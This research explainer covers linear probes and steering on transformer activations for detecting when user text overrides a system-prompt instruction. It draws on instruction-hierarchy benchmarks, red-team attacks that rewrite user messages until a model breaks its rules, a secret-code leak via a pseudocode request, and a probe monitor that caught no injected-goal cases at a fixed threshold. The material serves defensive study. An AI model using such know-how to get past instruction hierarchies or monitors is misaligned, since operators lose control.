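# Detecting from a Transformer's Activations That User Input Has Overridden an Instruction

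## Instructions, the residual stream and linear probes

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Nearly all current ones are transformers, which turn each piece of text into a long list of numbers and rework those numbers layer by layer to predict what comes next. Companies that build products on such a model usually begin every conversation with a system prompt, which contains standing instructions such as "answer only in French" or "keep to the subject of banking". A user may then ask for the opposite. The user's text overrides an instruction if it causes the model to drop an instruction it would otherwise have followed. An operator can see this in the model's answer. The question is whether the operator can also detect it from the numbers inside the model, which are computed before the answer.

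If the system prompt says "answer in at most 20 words" and the user says "write at least 100 words", no answer can satisfy both, and a program can check which demand was met by counting words. Sometimes neither is met, as with an answer of sixty words. *Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) used 1,200 conflicts of this kind, built from 100 writing tasks and six pairs of incompatible demands, such as at least 300 words against fewer than 50. Six models from 2024 met a single demand on its own in 74.8% to 90.8% of cases. When the system prompt and the user disagreed, the models' average rates of satisfying only the system's demand ran from 9.6% to 45.8%. Those scores are now out of date, though *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) still uses the test. The same sort of conflict can go either way, which gives anyone building a detector two groups of cases to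 compare.

### From a conversation to a sequence of tokens

Software splits the developer's and the user's text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, and a standard transformer receives them all as a single sequence. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* explains that a chat model continues this sequence as any other language model does. The chat template converts a list of messages, each with a role and content, into the sequence. It inserts control tokens that mark where each message begins, whose it is and where it ends.

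In the 20-word case, the sequence is, in order, a marker that opens the system message, the tokens of "answer in at most 20 words", a closing marker, a marker that opens the user's turn, the tokens of "write at least 100 words", another closing marker, and a marker that opens the assistant's turn. Without that last marker, some models continue the user's message instead of replying to it. Because prompts often end with such a marker, the last prompt token, which is the final position the model processes before it starts its answer, is part of the template rather than a word someone typed.

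Chat templates vary considerably. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B were fine-tuned from the same base model but mark the user's turn with different tokens, and *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) reports the same kind of variation across model families.

System text comes from the developer or operator, and user text comes from whoever is typing. Tool text is returned when the model runs a web search, opens a file or calls a program, so a third party may have written it. Prompt injection, which is text that tries to replace the instructions a model was given, can appear in user text or tool text. How the two are separated depends partly on the prompt format. The format OpenAI (2025) published for its gpt-oss models gives a tool's output its own message, whereas the template in *JoyInside-VLM-Agent* (2026) puts tool results inside user messages and marks them only with tags. A finding about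 injected tool results may therefore not hold for text that a user typed, even where the two look alike in the token sequence.

Roles are also ranked. The gpt-oss format puts system messages first, then developer messages, then user messages, with tool output last. What most people call the system prompt goes in the developer message in this format. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a "Chain of Command" for deciding which instructions apply. A model can learn this ranking only in training, because nothing in the standard architecture gives tokens from the system prompt more weight than tokens from the user.

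### The residual stream and attention

At each token position the model keeps a vector, a list of numbers whose length d runs from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. The vector starts out as the token's embedding, the entry that the model has stored for that item of the vocabulary. Every layer then computes something and adds the result. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. Leaving out some rescaling steps, the vector after layer l is

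h_l = h_(l−1) + a_l + m_l

where a_l is the output of the layer's attention block and m_l the output of its feed-forward block, which works on each position separately. Since layers only add, whatever one layer writes stays in the sum until a later layer writes something that cancels it. An activation is the value that such an internal vector takes on a given input. Most of the work on overrides deals with activations of the residual stream.

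Attention is the part that moves information between positions. An attention block has several heads. For position i, a head computes a weight A_ij for each position j that it can draw on, and the weights add up to 1. It takes a transformed copy v_j of the vector at each of those positions, computes the weighted sum of the copies, multiplies the sum by another matrix and adds the result to the stream at position i. In the 20-word case, a head at the last prompt token could put most of its weight on the token "20", or on the token "100", or split it between them. In the models discussed here, a position can draw only on itself and earlier positions, so the user's request cannot change the vectors at the system instruction's tokens.

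Processing the prompt and writing the answer are different phases. The model first handles all the prompt's positions together, in one pass through the layers. At the end of that pass it converts the top-layer vector at the last prompt token into a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and software picks one. That token joins the sequence, the model computes vectors for the new position, and so on until the answer ends. This is why so many experiments take their measurements at the last prompt token. Zhao, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts*, give exactly this reason: the vector there produces the first token of the answer. (Their conflicts set a supplied document against facts the model had stored in training, not one instruction against another.)

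Reasoning models write a chain of thought before they answer, so the first token after the prompt usually belongs to the reasoning. The answer may begin thousands of tokens later.

### Linear probes

A linear probe is a small classifier that takes an activation as its input. It multiplies each component of the activation h by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant b, and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

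p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ is the sigmoid. Suppose h had only two components, 1.0 and 0.5, and the probe had weights 2 and −1 and constant −0.5. Then w·h + b = 2.0 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 1.0, and p is about 0.73. A real probe does the same calculation with thousands of components. The vector w is a direction in activation space, and the score measures how far h lies along it.

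To train a probe for the 20-word case, a researcher would run the model on many conflicts about length, save the activation at the last prompt token at some layer, and count the words in each answer. The label is y = 1 if the model wrote the 100 words and y = 0 if it kept to 20. An optimiser then searches for the w and b that minimise the average of −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]. This quantity, the logistic loss, grows quickly when the probe is confident and wrong. Only w and b change during training. The language model stays frozen, as *Telling FIBS* (2026) specifies for its probes against sabotage and deception.

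A linear probe with d weights and a constant can almost always fit any labels on d + 1 examples, even random ones. With a few hundred conversations and vectors of 4,000 components, a perfect score on the training data is therefore meaningless. Researchers penalise large weights and test the probe on examples it was not trained on. *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) used five-fold cross-validation, which splits the data into five parts, trains on four, tests on the fifth, and repeats until each part has been used for testing. It fitted a separate probe for every combination of layer and token position examined. Reporting only the best layer from such a search slightly inflates the score, because the test data were used to choose the layer, unless that layer is then tested on a further set of held-out examples.

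Alain and Bengio introduced the linear classifier probe in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) to study what individual layers contribute. A bigger classifier would often score higher, but *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) gives the usual reason for keeping probes linear. A flexible classifier can draw complicated boundaries that match no direction in the residual stream, while a linear probe succeeds only if the property is already there in a simple form. A linear probe's success is therefore evidence that an activation contains the property, but not that the model uses it.

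### AUROC

Researchers usually summarize a probe's quality with the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of positives the probe correctly flags against the share of negatives it wrongly flags, over all thresholds. Google's *Classification* course page explains that the area is the chance that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one. A tie counts as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0.

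Suppose a probe scores four conversations from the 20-word case. The two in which the user's text overrode the limit score 0.9 and 0.6, and the two in which the model followed the limit score 0.7 and 0.2. There are four ways to pair an overridden conversation with a followed one. The overridden conversation scores higher in every pair except 0.6 and 0.7, so the AUROC is 3/4, or 0.75.

A monitor has to do something else: raise an alarm or stay quiet, case by case. For that somebody must pick a threshold, and the AUROC doesn't contain one. The same four scores give quite different monitors:

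| Alarm if the score exceeds | Overridden cases caught | False alarms on followed cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| 0.5 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| 0.1 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |

The AUROC is 0.75 in every row. Halving all four scores would leave it at 0.75, but a monitor with a threshold of 0.5 would then never raise an alarm. Because the AUROC averages over all pairs, it depends little on the few negatives with the highest scores, which determine how many overrides a monitor can catch when it must rarely raise a false alarm.

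A probe with a high AUROC can still miss every positive case at a fixed threshold, as Gao (2026) found in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*. The study used injected tool results, not user text. Its probe predicted whether an agent (a model that acts through tools) would carry out the injected goal, and reached an AUROC of 0.922. At a threshold chosen in advance to keep false alarms to 5%, the probe caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the goal. Part of the gap between these results comes from a change of unit, since the AUROC ranked single attempts while the 5% limit applied to cases of ten attempts each. The sample was also slightly smaller than the minimum of 40 positive cases that Gao had set beforehand.

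### Difference-of-means directions and steering

There is a way to get a direction without training anything. Average the activations of the positive cases, average those of the negative cases, and subtract:

v = μ₊ − μ₋

For the 20-word case, μ₊ would be the mean activation over conversations where the reply had 100 words or more, and μ₋ the mean over those where it stayed within 20. The product v·h then serves as a score, much like a probe's. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that if the examples come in pairs, the subtraction cancels whatever the two members of a pair share. An early method, Activation Addition, used a single pair of prompts. Later methods average over many, according to *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026).

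A trained probe takes into account how much the activations vary within each group, which a difference of means ignores. Suppose the means of two groups differ by 1 in each of two components, and the components vary independently within each group, with a variance of 1 in the first and 100 in the second. The difference of means weights both components equally. The Fisher discriminant, the classical formula for separating such groups, divides each difference by the variance, so it gives the second component a hundredth of the weight of the first. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about logistic probes, which can separate groups better than the difference of means.

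The main use of v is steering, which means adding a chosen vector to the activations during a run to see how behaviour changes. The new activation is h′ = h + αv, where α sets the strength and a negative α pushes the other way. Because steering changes the activations instead of only reading them, it can provide causal evidence that a probe cannot. For example, one could subtract v when the user's text would normally override the instruction, then check whether the answer shrinks back to 20 words.

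Esakkiraja and colleagues ran a similar test on a different choice, whether a reasoning model calls a tool. Their probes predicted the choice before the first token of reasoning, with an AUROC above 0.90 for both models on both benchmarks. Steering along the difference of means reversed the choice in 7% to 79% of held-out examples, depending on the model and the benchmark. As a control, they added a vector of similar size from an unrelated true-or-false task, and it reversed none. The size of the perturbation alone therefore does not explain the reversals, although the steering effect was weak at the low end of the range.

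The best direction for detecting a concept may differ from the best direction for changing it. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested directions between a variance-adjusted discriminant and the plain difference of means in three models, holding the side effects on unrelated text constant. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best direction for steering was closer to the difference of means than the best direction for probing was. Their concepts were truthfulness and sentiment, so instruction conflicts might behave differently. But if the pattern holds there, a probe could rank overridden cases well along a direction that barely changes the length of the answer, and a failed attempt at steering along that direction would not show that the probe was useless as a detector.

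## What it means for user input to override an instruction

User text overrides an instruction if the model follows the instruction when the conflicting text is absent but not when it is present. To label conversations for training an override probe, a researcher therefore has to compare the model's responses with and without that text. One response is not enough, because a model that writes 120 words under a 20-word limit might have done so whatever the user wrote.

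### Testing with four conditions

Take one task, say "explain how a bicycle stays upright", and run it in four versions: with and without the 20-word limit in the system prompt, and with and without the user's demand for at least 100 words. Software usually draws each token at random from the model's probabilities, so the researcher runs each version many times and compares rates. The figures below are invented:

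| Condition | 20 words or fewer | 100 words or more | In between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 5% | 60% | 35% |
| Task and system limit | 95% | 0% | 5% |
| Task and user demand | 0% | 90% | 10% |
| Task, limit and demand | 30% | 55% | 15% |

When the user's demand is added to the limit, the share of short answers falls from 95% to 30%, and this fall is the override. The runs without a limit help us interpret it correctly. If the model had also kept to 20 words in 95% of the task-only runs, it would have been brief by default, and the limit might have had no effect. If it had reached 100 words in only 20% of the runs with the demand alone, short answers under both instructions could mean that the model is bad at writing long ones.

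The rates do not identify the conversations in which the demand made the model break the limit. Here, that happened in at least 65% of cases (95 minus 30) and at most 70%, because 30% of the answers stayed short despite the demand. A probe needs a label for each conversation. If the software always picks the most probable token, a single rerun without the demand is enough to set the label y, which is 1 if the model keeps to the limit without the demand but breaks it with the demand. Labels taken only from the runs with both instructions would also count cases where the model would have broken the limit anyway. Such cases can be common, since the weakest model in the tests by Geng and colleagues failed to follow a single, unopposed instruction about a quarter of the time.

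A researcher who removes the user's demand should replace it with a neutral sentence of the same length, because otherwise the limit also moves closer to the answer. It also helps to swap the demands, so that the system prompt asks for 100 words and the user for 20, because models have length biases of their own. When Geng and colleagues put both demands in the user's message, with no ranking between them, Qwen-7B tended strongly toward answers under 50 words and Llama-8B toward answers over 300. A long answer from Llama-8B is therefore weak evidence that the user's role affected the length.

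Instead of subtracting, Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts*, divide performance under conflict by performance without it. They call this ratio conflict resistance, and it would be 30/95, or 32%, in the invented example. The ratio makes it easier to compare models that differ in basic skill. It can exceed 100% when a model does the higher-ranked task better with a conflict than without one. Chen and colleagues saw this in a few cases after training models to resist conflicts, and regard it as a fault.

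### Five events that can come apart

People often say that a model "was overridden" when they mean one of several different things:

| Event | In the 20-word case | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| A competing instruction is present | The user's message contains "write at least 100 words" | Read the input |
| The model registers the conflict | Its reasoning or activations reflect the clash between the two lengths | Read the reasoning, or train a probe |
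| The model follows one side | It aims for 20 words or for 100 | Compare the four conditions |
| The user had permission | The operator's rules let users change the length | Read the rules |
| The model carries out its choice correctly | Having aimed for 20 words, it writes 20 and not 26 | Count the words |

Registering a conflict between the system's demand and the user's does not determine which one a model satisfies. In tests by Geng and colleagues, Llama-70B mentioned the conflict in 20.3% of its answers, more than any other model. In those answers, it satisfied only the user's demand 37.7% of the time and only the system's 30.7% of the time. GPT-4o mentioned the conflict in 12.0% of its answers. Of those, it satisfied the user's demand in 0.7%, the system's in 47.9%, and neither in the rest.

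Kariyappa and Suh (2026), in *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, found an even wider gap between identifying a conflict when asked and obeying the higher-ranked instruction. Their system prompt told Gemma-4-31B to respond only in English, and the user's last message asked it to rewrite its previous response in French. With eight harmless exchanges between the two, the model never kept to English. Yet when asked whether the latest message conflicted with a higher-ranked instruction, the same model answered correctly almost every time. The question may have drawn attention to the conflict, so this doesn't prove that the model registered it while writing French, but it does show that the conversation contained enough information for the model to identify it.

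They also tried inserting a warning whenever such a check found a conflict. They then gave another model up to eight attempts to write a user message that made the target model break the system's rule, refining the message each time. The check fired on almost all the attacks that still succeeded, so the target model had usually received an explicit warning and broken the rule anyway. A detector of competing instructions could be very accurate on these conversations and still not separate the successful attacks from the failed ones.

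### Authorised and unauthorised overrides

Suppose the system prompt reads "answer in at most 20 words unless the user asks for more". A model that writes 100 words at the user's request is still following the prompt as a whole, even though the request has lifted the limit, so the override is authorised. If the prompt contains no such exception and the operator's rules don't let users change the length, the same 100-word answer is an unauthorised override.

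Whether user input may override an instruction therefore has to be determined from outside the answer, and AI companies publish rules about it. OpenAI announced its current rules on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to those constraints. The update revised the chain of command, but Mowshowitz compared the old and new texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and judged them similar in practice.

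An earlier version, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), ranks instructions at five levels, from highest to lowest: root, system, developer, user and guideline. Root rules bind everyone, and only OpenAI can set system-level rules. OpenAI also writes defaults into the lower levels. A user can change a user-level default by asking explicitly, and can change a guideline by implication. For example, a request to talk like a realistic pirate lifts the guideline against swearing. Users cannot change a developer's instructions, so a developer's 20-word limit stands unless the developer has made an exception. Users can replace their own earlier instructions, because a later message at the same level supersedes an earlier one. Tool results, quoted text and the model's own previous messages have no authority unless a higher-ranked instruction gives them some.

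A probe that detects only that user input has overridden a limit will also fire when the operator permitted the override. It could isolate unauthorised overrides only if the activations also reflected whether the operator had given permission. Otherwise, a separate program would have to check.

### Cases that strain the definition

If a model follows a word limit only 40% of the time when the user doesn't oppose it, then in most conversations the user's input has nothing to override. Even when the user demands a longer answer and the model writes 100 words, the cause may be that the model is poor at following limits.

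Partial compliance is harder to classify. Suppose the model answers in 60 words, which breaks the system's limit but doesn't meet the user's demand. This is an override if the model would have kept to 20 words without that demand, but a researcher who labels conversations by whether the user got what they asked for would count it as a negative. Scoring rules for partial compliance also differ. Geng and colleagues put an answer that mixes capitals with lowercase, or adds a translation, in the group that satisfies neither side. *IHEval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) marks a model down for carrying out both instructions, because it has treated them as equals. However, one version of the score ignores an answer's first or last line, so a short apology to the user doesn't lower it.

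Sometimes an instruction does not apply to the user's task. An online shop might tell its model to keep product descriptions under 20 words, and a user might ask for a complaint letter of at least 100. The model would have written a long letter even without the user's "at least 100", so the four conditions correctly show no override, provided the task stays the same throughout. A detector that looks for conflicting lengths could easily raise a false alarm. Kariyappa and Suh give an example with third-party text, in which the system prompt forbids sharing project details outside the company and an email asks for a release date. The email's question is only material to report if the user wants a summary of new emails, but it becomes a request that conflicts with the system prompt if the user wants the model to reply to them.

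An instruction can also fade over a long conversation without anyone contradicting it. To tell fading from override, a researcher has to add the same number of turns to the runs with and without the user's demand. Kariyappa and Suh have some of the necessary data for Gemma-4-31B. When the final user message was compatible with the system's formatting rules, the model still followed them 96.1% of the time after eight inserted exchanges, so the added exchanges alone had little effect. In their English-only test, where the user asked for French, the share of English answers fell from 61.7% after one inserted exchange to zero after eight. The two tests use different instructions, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that the added exchanges mostly made the instruction easier to override.

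In the English-only test, if the user doesn't request French, the model would presumably answer in English whether or not the system prompt required it, so we can't use those runs to measure the rule's effect. The useful comparison is between responses to a request for French with and without the English-only rule. If the model answers only in French in both cases, the rule has no measurable influence left.

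### How often user text wins

*IHEval* comes close to the comparison that the definition requires. It contains 3,538 examples in nine tasks, some of which involve conflicts with tool results, so its overall average mixes user text with third-party text. Its rule-following tasks set the system prompt against the user alone. The system prompt gives formatting rules, and the user's message either just asks a question or adds an incompatible rule. Zhang and colleagues tested 13 models, all now old. These are the single-turn scores for following the system's rules:

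| Model | No conflicting user rule | Conflicting user rule | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.6 | 49.5 | 36.1 |
| Qwen-2 72B | 82.1 | 35.8 | 46.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 82.3 | 33.9 | 48.4 |
| Mistral-Large | 81.7 | 25.2 | 56.5 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 68.4 | 10.8 | 57.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 82.9 | 14.3 | 68.6 |

When the instruction and the user input don't conflict, five of the six models score within four points of one another. Their ability to follow a rule is a poor predictor of whether they will keep following it when a user objects.

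The scores do not measure how often the user's rule overrode the system's, since an answer that breaks both rules also loses points. Geng and colleagues offer a better measure, which uses only the answers that satisfied exactly one of the two rules. Of these answers, 85.6% followed the user's rule for Qwen-7B, 76.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 52.5% for GPT-4o-mini. On short prompts, adding "You must always follow this constraint" to the system prompt raised the share of GPT-4o's answers that satisfied the system's rule from 47.0% to 63.8%.

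Later text can displace an instruction even if no user argues against it. In *Do as I Say, Not as I Do*, Camassa and Shiller (2026) gave models an instruction, such as to answer every question with "USA", followed by 1 to 50 assistant turns they had written themselves that all broke it, such as by answering "EU". They then checked whether the model followed the instruction in its next turn. The instruction was in the user's first message, so this was not a test of system prompts. Across 13 models and all conversation lengths, the models followed instructions to repeat a fixed phrase 27% of the time on average, from 1% for Qwen3 235B to 99% for Llama 3.3 70B. When the instruction called for a full response, such as a translation into Russian where the earlier turns were in French, the average was 43%.

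Reasoning before the answer helped a lot in the two models that Camassa and Shiller tested with and without it. GPT-5.2 rose from 57% to 92% on the full-response tasks, and Hermes-4 70B rose from 4% to 60%. Their result counts as an override by later text, though not by user text. A detector built around competing instructions could miss this kind of override, because these conversations contained none and the assistant's turns only set an example.

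In October 2026, Chen and colleagues reported newer figures for conflicts between system and user text. They wrote 9,544 test cases in which the system prompt and the user each ask the model to process the other's message. In one case, the system prompt says to wrap the user's message in tags, and the user says to swap upper and lower case in the system prompt. Before any extra training, six open-weight models produced exactly the output the system prompt called for in between 9.7% (Qwen3.6-27B) and 55.0% (Nemotron3.5-Lightning) of cases. None of these studies covers the strongest proprietary models of late 2026. This gap matters less for work on probes, because outside researchers can read activations only in models whose weights they can download.

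The 9.7% looks like a collapse of the system prompt's authority. It is mostly something else.

### Where the failure occurs

Kariyappa and Suh divide the handling of a conflict into three stages. The model has to identify the relevant instructions, resolve the conflict between them according to rank, and realise the result in its answer. They write the correct result of the middle stage as a set. If I is the set of all instructions in the conversation, the active set is

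A = I \ {i ∈ I : some j ∈ I outranks i and conflicts with it}

In the 20-word case, I contains the limit and the demand, and A contains only the limit. If the system prompt makes an exception for users who want more, the limit and the demand no longer conflict, so A contains both.

A failure is classified by the earliest stage that went wrong. It is an identification failure if the model's written reasoning omits or misstates an instruction that belongs in A. It is a resolution failure if the model states the relevant instructions correctly but derives the wrong set from them, for instance by ranking the user above the system. It is a realisation failure if the reasoning is correct but the answer still does not comply. To classify real failures, Kariyappa and Suh checked each answer with a program, then had a language model judge the reasoning behind the non-compliant ones.

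The mix depended on the model, the task and the length of the conversation. When the system prompt and the user's message were adjacent, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B mostly failed to resolve formatting conflicts. With more exchanges in between, it increasingly failed to identify the system's rule at all. In tests where the user tried to extract protected text or get around access rules, most of Claude Sonnet 4.6's failures were failures of realisation. In one of these tests, the system prompt contained a secret code and an instruction not to include it in the answer. The user asked for the system's instructions as pseudocode. The model noted in its reasoning that the code must stay out of the answer, then wrote pseudocode that contained it.

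Chen and colleagues applied the same three stages to the answers that matched neither the system's target nor the user's. For Qwen3.6-27B, 97.5% of these were failures of realisation, in which the model stated the right choice but then made a mistake in processing the text. Realisation was the largest category for eight of the nine models analysed. For the ninth, Gemma4-12B, 53.9% were failures of identification. These tasks require manipulating characters exactly, which is hard for language models, so the shares would probably be different for a word limit.

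All of this relies on written reasoning, which Kariyappa and Suh treat as evidence of what the model computes, not as a complete record of it. Their caution is justified, because Esakkiraja and colleagues could often use probes to predict whether a model would call a tool before it had written any reasoning. The outcome may therefore have been settled before the stage at which the text goes wrong.

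The stage at which a model fails also affects what a probe could find. If the model failed to identify the length limit, its activations near the start of the answer may contain little trace of it. If it identified both the limit and the length the user asked for but ranked them wrongly, the activations may contain both lengths and a preference for the user's. In the secret-code case, a probe that correctly read the model's stated choice would have predicted compliance with the instruction, but the model would still have leaked the code. That leak counts as an override if the model keeps the code out of its answer when nobody asks for pseudocode. A 26-word answer under a 20-word limit is not an override if the model also exceeds the limit when no user has asked for a longer answer.

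## Where in the model a later override can leave a trace

In a standard transformer, later text cannot change the vectors at earlier tokens, so any trace of an override has to be at the user's tokens or after them. Suppose the instruction is "answer in at most 20 words" and a user later demands 100 words. A probe on the instruction's tokens cannot detect an override, because its score is the same whether the user demands 100 words or never mentions length.

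### Why the instruction's own vectors cannot change

The reason is causal attention, the rule that each token position can read only itself and earlier positions. An attention head at position i computes a score s_ij for each position j from the vectors at i and j, then turns the scores into weights:

A_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ_(k≤i) exp(s_ik) for j ≤ i, and A_ij = 0 for j > i

Software enforces the second part by setting the scores of later positions to minus infinity before it exponentiates them.

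Information about the user's text can't reach the instruction's positions, even indirectly through dozens of layers. Let x_1, …, x_n be the tokens, and let h_i^l be the vector at position i after layer l. Induction over layers shows that h_i^l depends only on x_1, …, x_i for every layer l.

Before the first layer, h_i^0 is the embedding of x_i, plus a position vector in some models. It does not depend on any later token, so the claim holds for l = 0.

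Now suppose the claim holds after layer l − 1. The attention block at position i computes its scores, weights and weighted sum only from the vectors at positions 1 to i. By assumption, each of those vectors depends only on tokens up to its own position, so the attention output a_i^l depends only on x_1, …, x_i. The feed-forward block and the rescaling steps work on each position separately, so they bring in nothing from later positions. The new vector, h_i^(l−1) + a_i^l + m_i^l, is therefore a sum of terms that depend only on x_1, …, x_i. So the claim holds after layer l and, by induction, after every layer.

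Suppose two conversations have the same system prompt, but the user demands 100 words in one and writes a neutral sentence in the other. The two runs produce the same vectors at every system prompt token in every layer, apart from rounding, so a linear probe or any other classifier gives the same score on both. Springer, Kotha and colleagues (2024) ran into the same problem in *Repetition Improves Language Model Embeddings*. They wanted vectors that summarise a sentence for a search engine, but the vectors for "She loves summer" were the same whether the sentence continued with "but dislikes the heat" or "for the warm evenings".

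If a researcher pairs an overridden conversation with a followed one under the same system prompt, a probe on the instruction's tokens gives both conversations the same score, so its AUROC is exactly 0.5. It can do better across different system prompts. In tests by Geng and colleagues, GPT-4o followed the system's rule more often when the rule was worded emphatically, so a probe that picked up such wording could predict fewer overrides. The probe would be estimating how easily users can override the instruction, without using any user input. Someone who pools many system prompts and splits the data at random could mistake that estimate for detection of an actual override.

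Companies that serve models use the same property to save computing time. For each token, a server stores the keys and values, the transformed copies of the token's vector that attention heads use to compute scores and weighted sums. When a new request begins with the same text as an earlier one, the server reuses them. *Mirage* (2026) explains that two requests can share keys and values only for an identical stretch starting at the first token, because a token's keys and values depend on everything before it. According to *Automatic Prefix Caching*, from the documentation of the open-source serving program vLLM, this reuse does not change the model's outputs. It would change them if later text could alter the stored keys and values.

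Anthropic's *Prompt caching* page describes a commercial version of prefix caching, which by default keeps a stored prefix for five minutes after its last use. When the user asks for 100 words, the server may already hold the keys and values for the 20-word limit, computed minutes earlier for another conversation. The stored prefix begins with the tool definitions, followed by the system prompt and then the messages. Nothing the user types can change the vectors at the system instruction, but editing a tool definition can, so experiments on overrides have to keep everything before the instruction fixed.

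### When the instruction's tokens can read the user's text

The proof requires causal attention in every layer, but some models don't use it for part of the input. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019) compared ordinary language models with a "prefix LM", in which all positions in the prompt can attend to one another and only the answer uses causal attention. If the system prompt and the user's message are both in the prefix, the vectors at "20" can depend on "100", and a probe there could in principle detect an override.

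Diffusion language models, which produce text by revising many positions over several steps, usually let every position read every other. *Esoteric Language Models* (2025) points out that the keys and values of any token in such models depend on the entire input. A server therefore can't reuse them exactly, and *Attention Is All You Need for KV Cache in Diffusion LLMs* (2025) describes how stored copies become outdated as the text develops.

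The result can still hold with two-way attention, though. Katz, Ringel and colleagues (2024), in *Segment-Based Attention Masking for GPTs*, fine-tuned Llama, Qwen and Mistral models so that tokens could attend to later tokens, but only within their own segment. The system prompt and the user's message were separate segments, so tokens in the system prompt still could not attend to anything from the user. Katz and colleagues kept the segments separate so that servers could continue to store the system prompt.

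With ordinary causal attention, the instruction's words can also take in the user's text if they are repeated after it. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025), in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, entered the whole prompt twice. The first copy's vectors stay the same, but every token in the second copy can attend to the entire first copy, including words that come after that token in the prompt. With reasoning switched off, this significantly improved accuracy in 47 of 70 combinations of model and test and significantly reduced it in none. In one test, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite was asked to name the 25th person on a list of 50, and its accuracy rose from 21.33% to 97.33%. Padding the prompt with full stops to the same length did not help, so the gain came from the repeated words.

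Springer and colleagues gave Mistral-7B sentences with the same first half but different second halves. They included each sentence twice in the input and averaged the vectors over the first half of the second copy. These averages were typically closer when the endings meant the same thing than when their meanings differed, so the vectors for the first half contained information about the second half.

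When an instruction is repeated later in a conversation, the new copy's vectors can reflect what the user has said since the original. One condition in *DIAL* (2026), a study of steering, repeats the instruction in every user turn, so the copy in turn ten can reflect the nine turns before it. Leviathan and colleagues observe that reasoning models often learn to repeat parts of the user's request. If a model writes "the system prompt limits me to 20 words" in its chain of thought, the vectors at that "20" can depend on the user's demand, and a probe could compare them with the vectors at the original "20". This comparison works only when the model restates the rule correctly, so it doesn't cover the identification failures that Kariyappa and Suh describe.

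### What a later position can pick up

Without a repeated instruction, the places to look are the positions that come after it:

| Position | What its vector can depend on |
|---|---|
| System instruction | The system prompt up to that token |
| User's demand | The whole instruction and the demand so far |
| Template tokens before the answer | The whole prompt |
| Reasoning and answer | The whole prompt and everything written so far |

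Activations at the user's tokens could reflect the conflict with the instruction as soon as the user's demand is recognisable. They could also reflect which of the two the model will follow, but that might appear only later, and researchers often look near the start of the assistant's turn.

A single attention head is enough to show how this works. Suppose the value vectors have two components. The instruction's is (1, 0), the user's demand has (0, 1), and a neutral token has (0, 0). At the reading position, which could be the last prompt token, the head adds these vectors up in proportion to its attention weights. Suppose that without the demand it puts 0.8 of its weight on the instruction and 0.2 on neutral text. Its output is

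0.8 × (1, 0) + 0.2 × (0, 0) = (0.8, 0)

When the user demands 100 words, suppose the weights become 0.3 on the instruction, 0.6 on the demand and 0.1 on neutral text. The output is now

0.3 × (1, 0) + 0.6 × (0, 1) + 0.1 × (0, 0) = (0.3, 0.6)

A probe on this output with weights (−1, 1) and no constant term gives −0.8 in the first case and −0.3 + 0.6 = 0.3 in the second. The instruction's value vector is (1, 0) in both cases, but less of it reaches the reading position in the second.

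The attention weights always add up to 1, so any weight the demand gains is lost by other tokens. Neutral text can also take weight from the instruction as it accumulates. If the instruction has an attention score of 5 and every neutral token has a score of 0, the instruction gets e⁵ / (e⁵ + 100), or 60%, of the weight when there are 100 neutral tokens, and 13% when there are 1,000. A trained model may counteract this by scoring the instruction higher. Still, *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites earlier work in which instructions faded within as few as eight rounds of conversation, with declining attention as one suggested cause.

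Suppose a long, harmless conversation reduces the weight on the instruction to 0.3 and leaves 0.7 on neutral text. The head's output is (0.3, 0), and the probe's score is −0.3:

| Case | Output | Probe score |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction, short neutral text | (0.8, 0) | −0.8 |
| Instruction, long neutral text | (0.3, 0) | −0.3 |
| Instruction and user's demand | (0.3, 0.6) | 0.3 |

The override and the harmless conversation reduce the first component by the same amount, so they differ only in the second. If all of a probe's negative examples were short conversations, it might well learn only to detect a weak instruction, and it would then flag both.

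A score of 0.3 shows that the head has copied something from the demand to the reading position. Later layers might use that information to write a long answer or to write "I can only give you 20 words", so the score doesn't prove that the model will write 100 words, either. In a real model, a probe on the residual stream also reads what many other heads have added.

### Comparing activations before and after the new text

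Since the trace lies in a change, one might measure the change directly. An activation delta is the activation after new text has entered the model minus the activation before:

Δ = h_after − h_before

Δ is zero at the instruction's own tokens, by the induction above, so the two activations must come from positions late enough to attend to the override. A convenient method is to add the same closing text to both versions of the prompt and take the activation at its last token.

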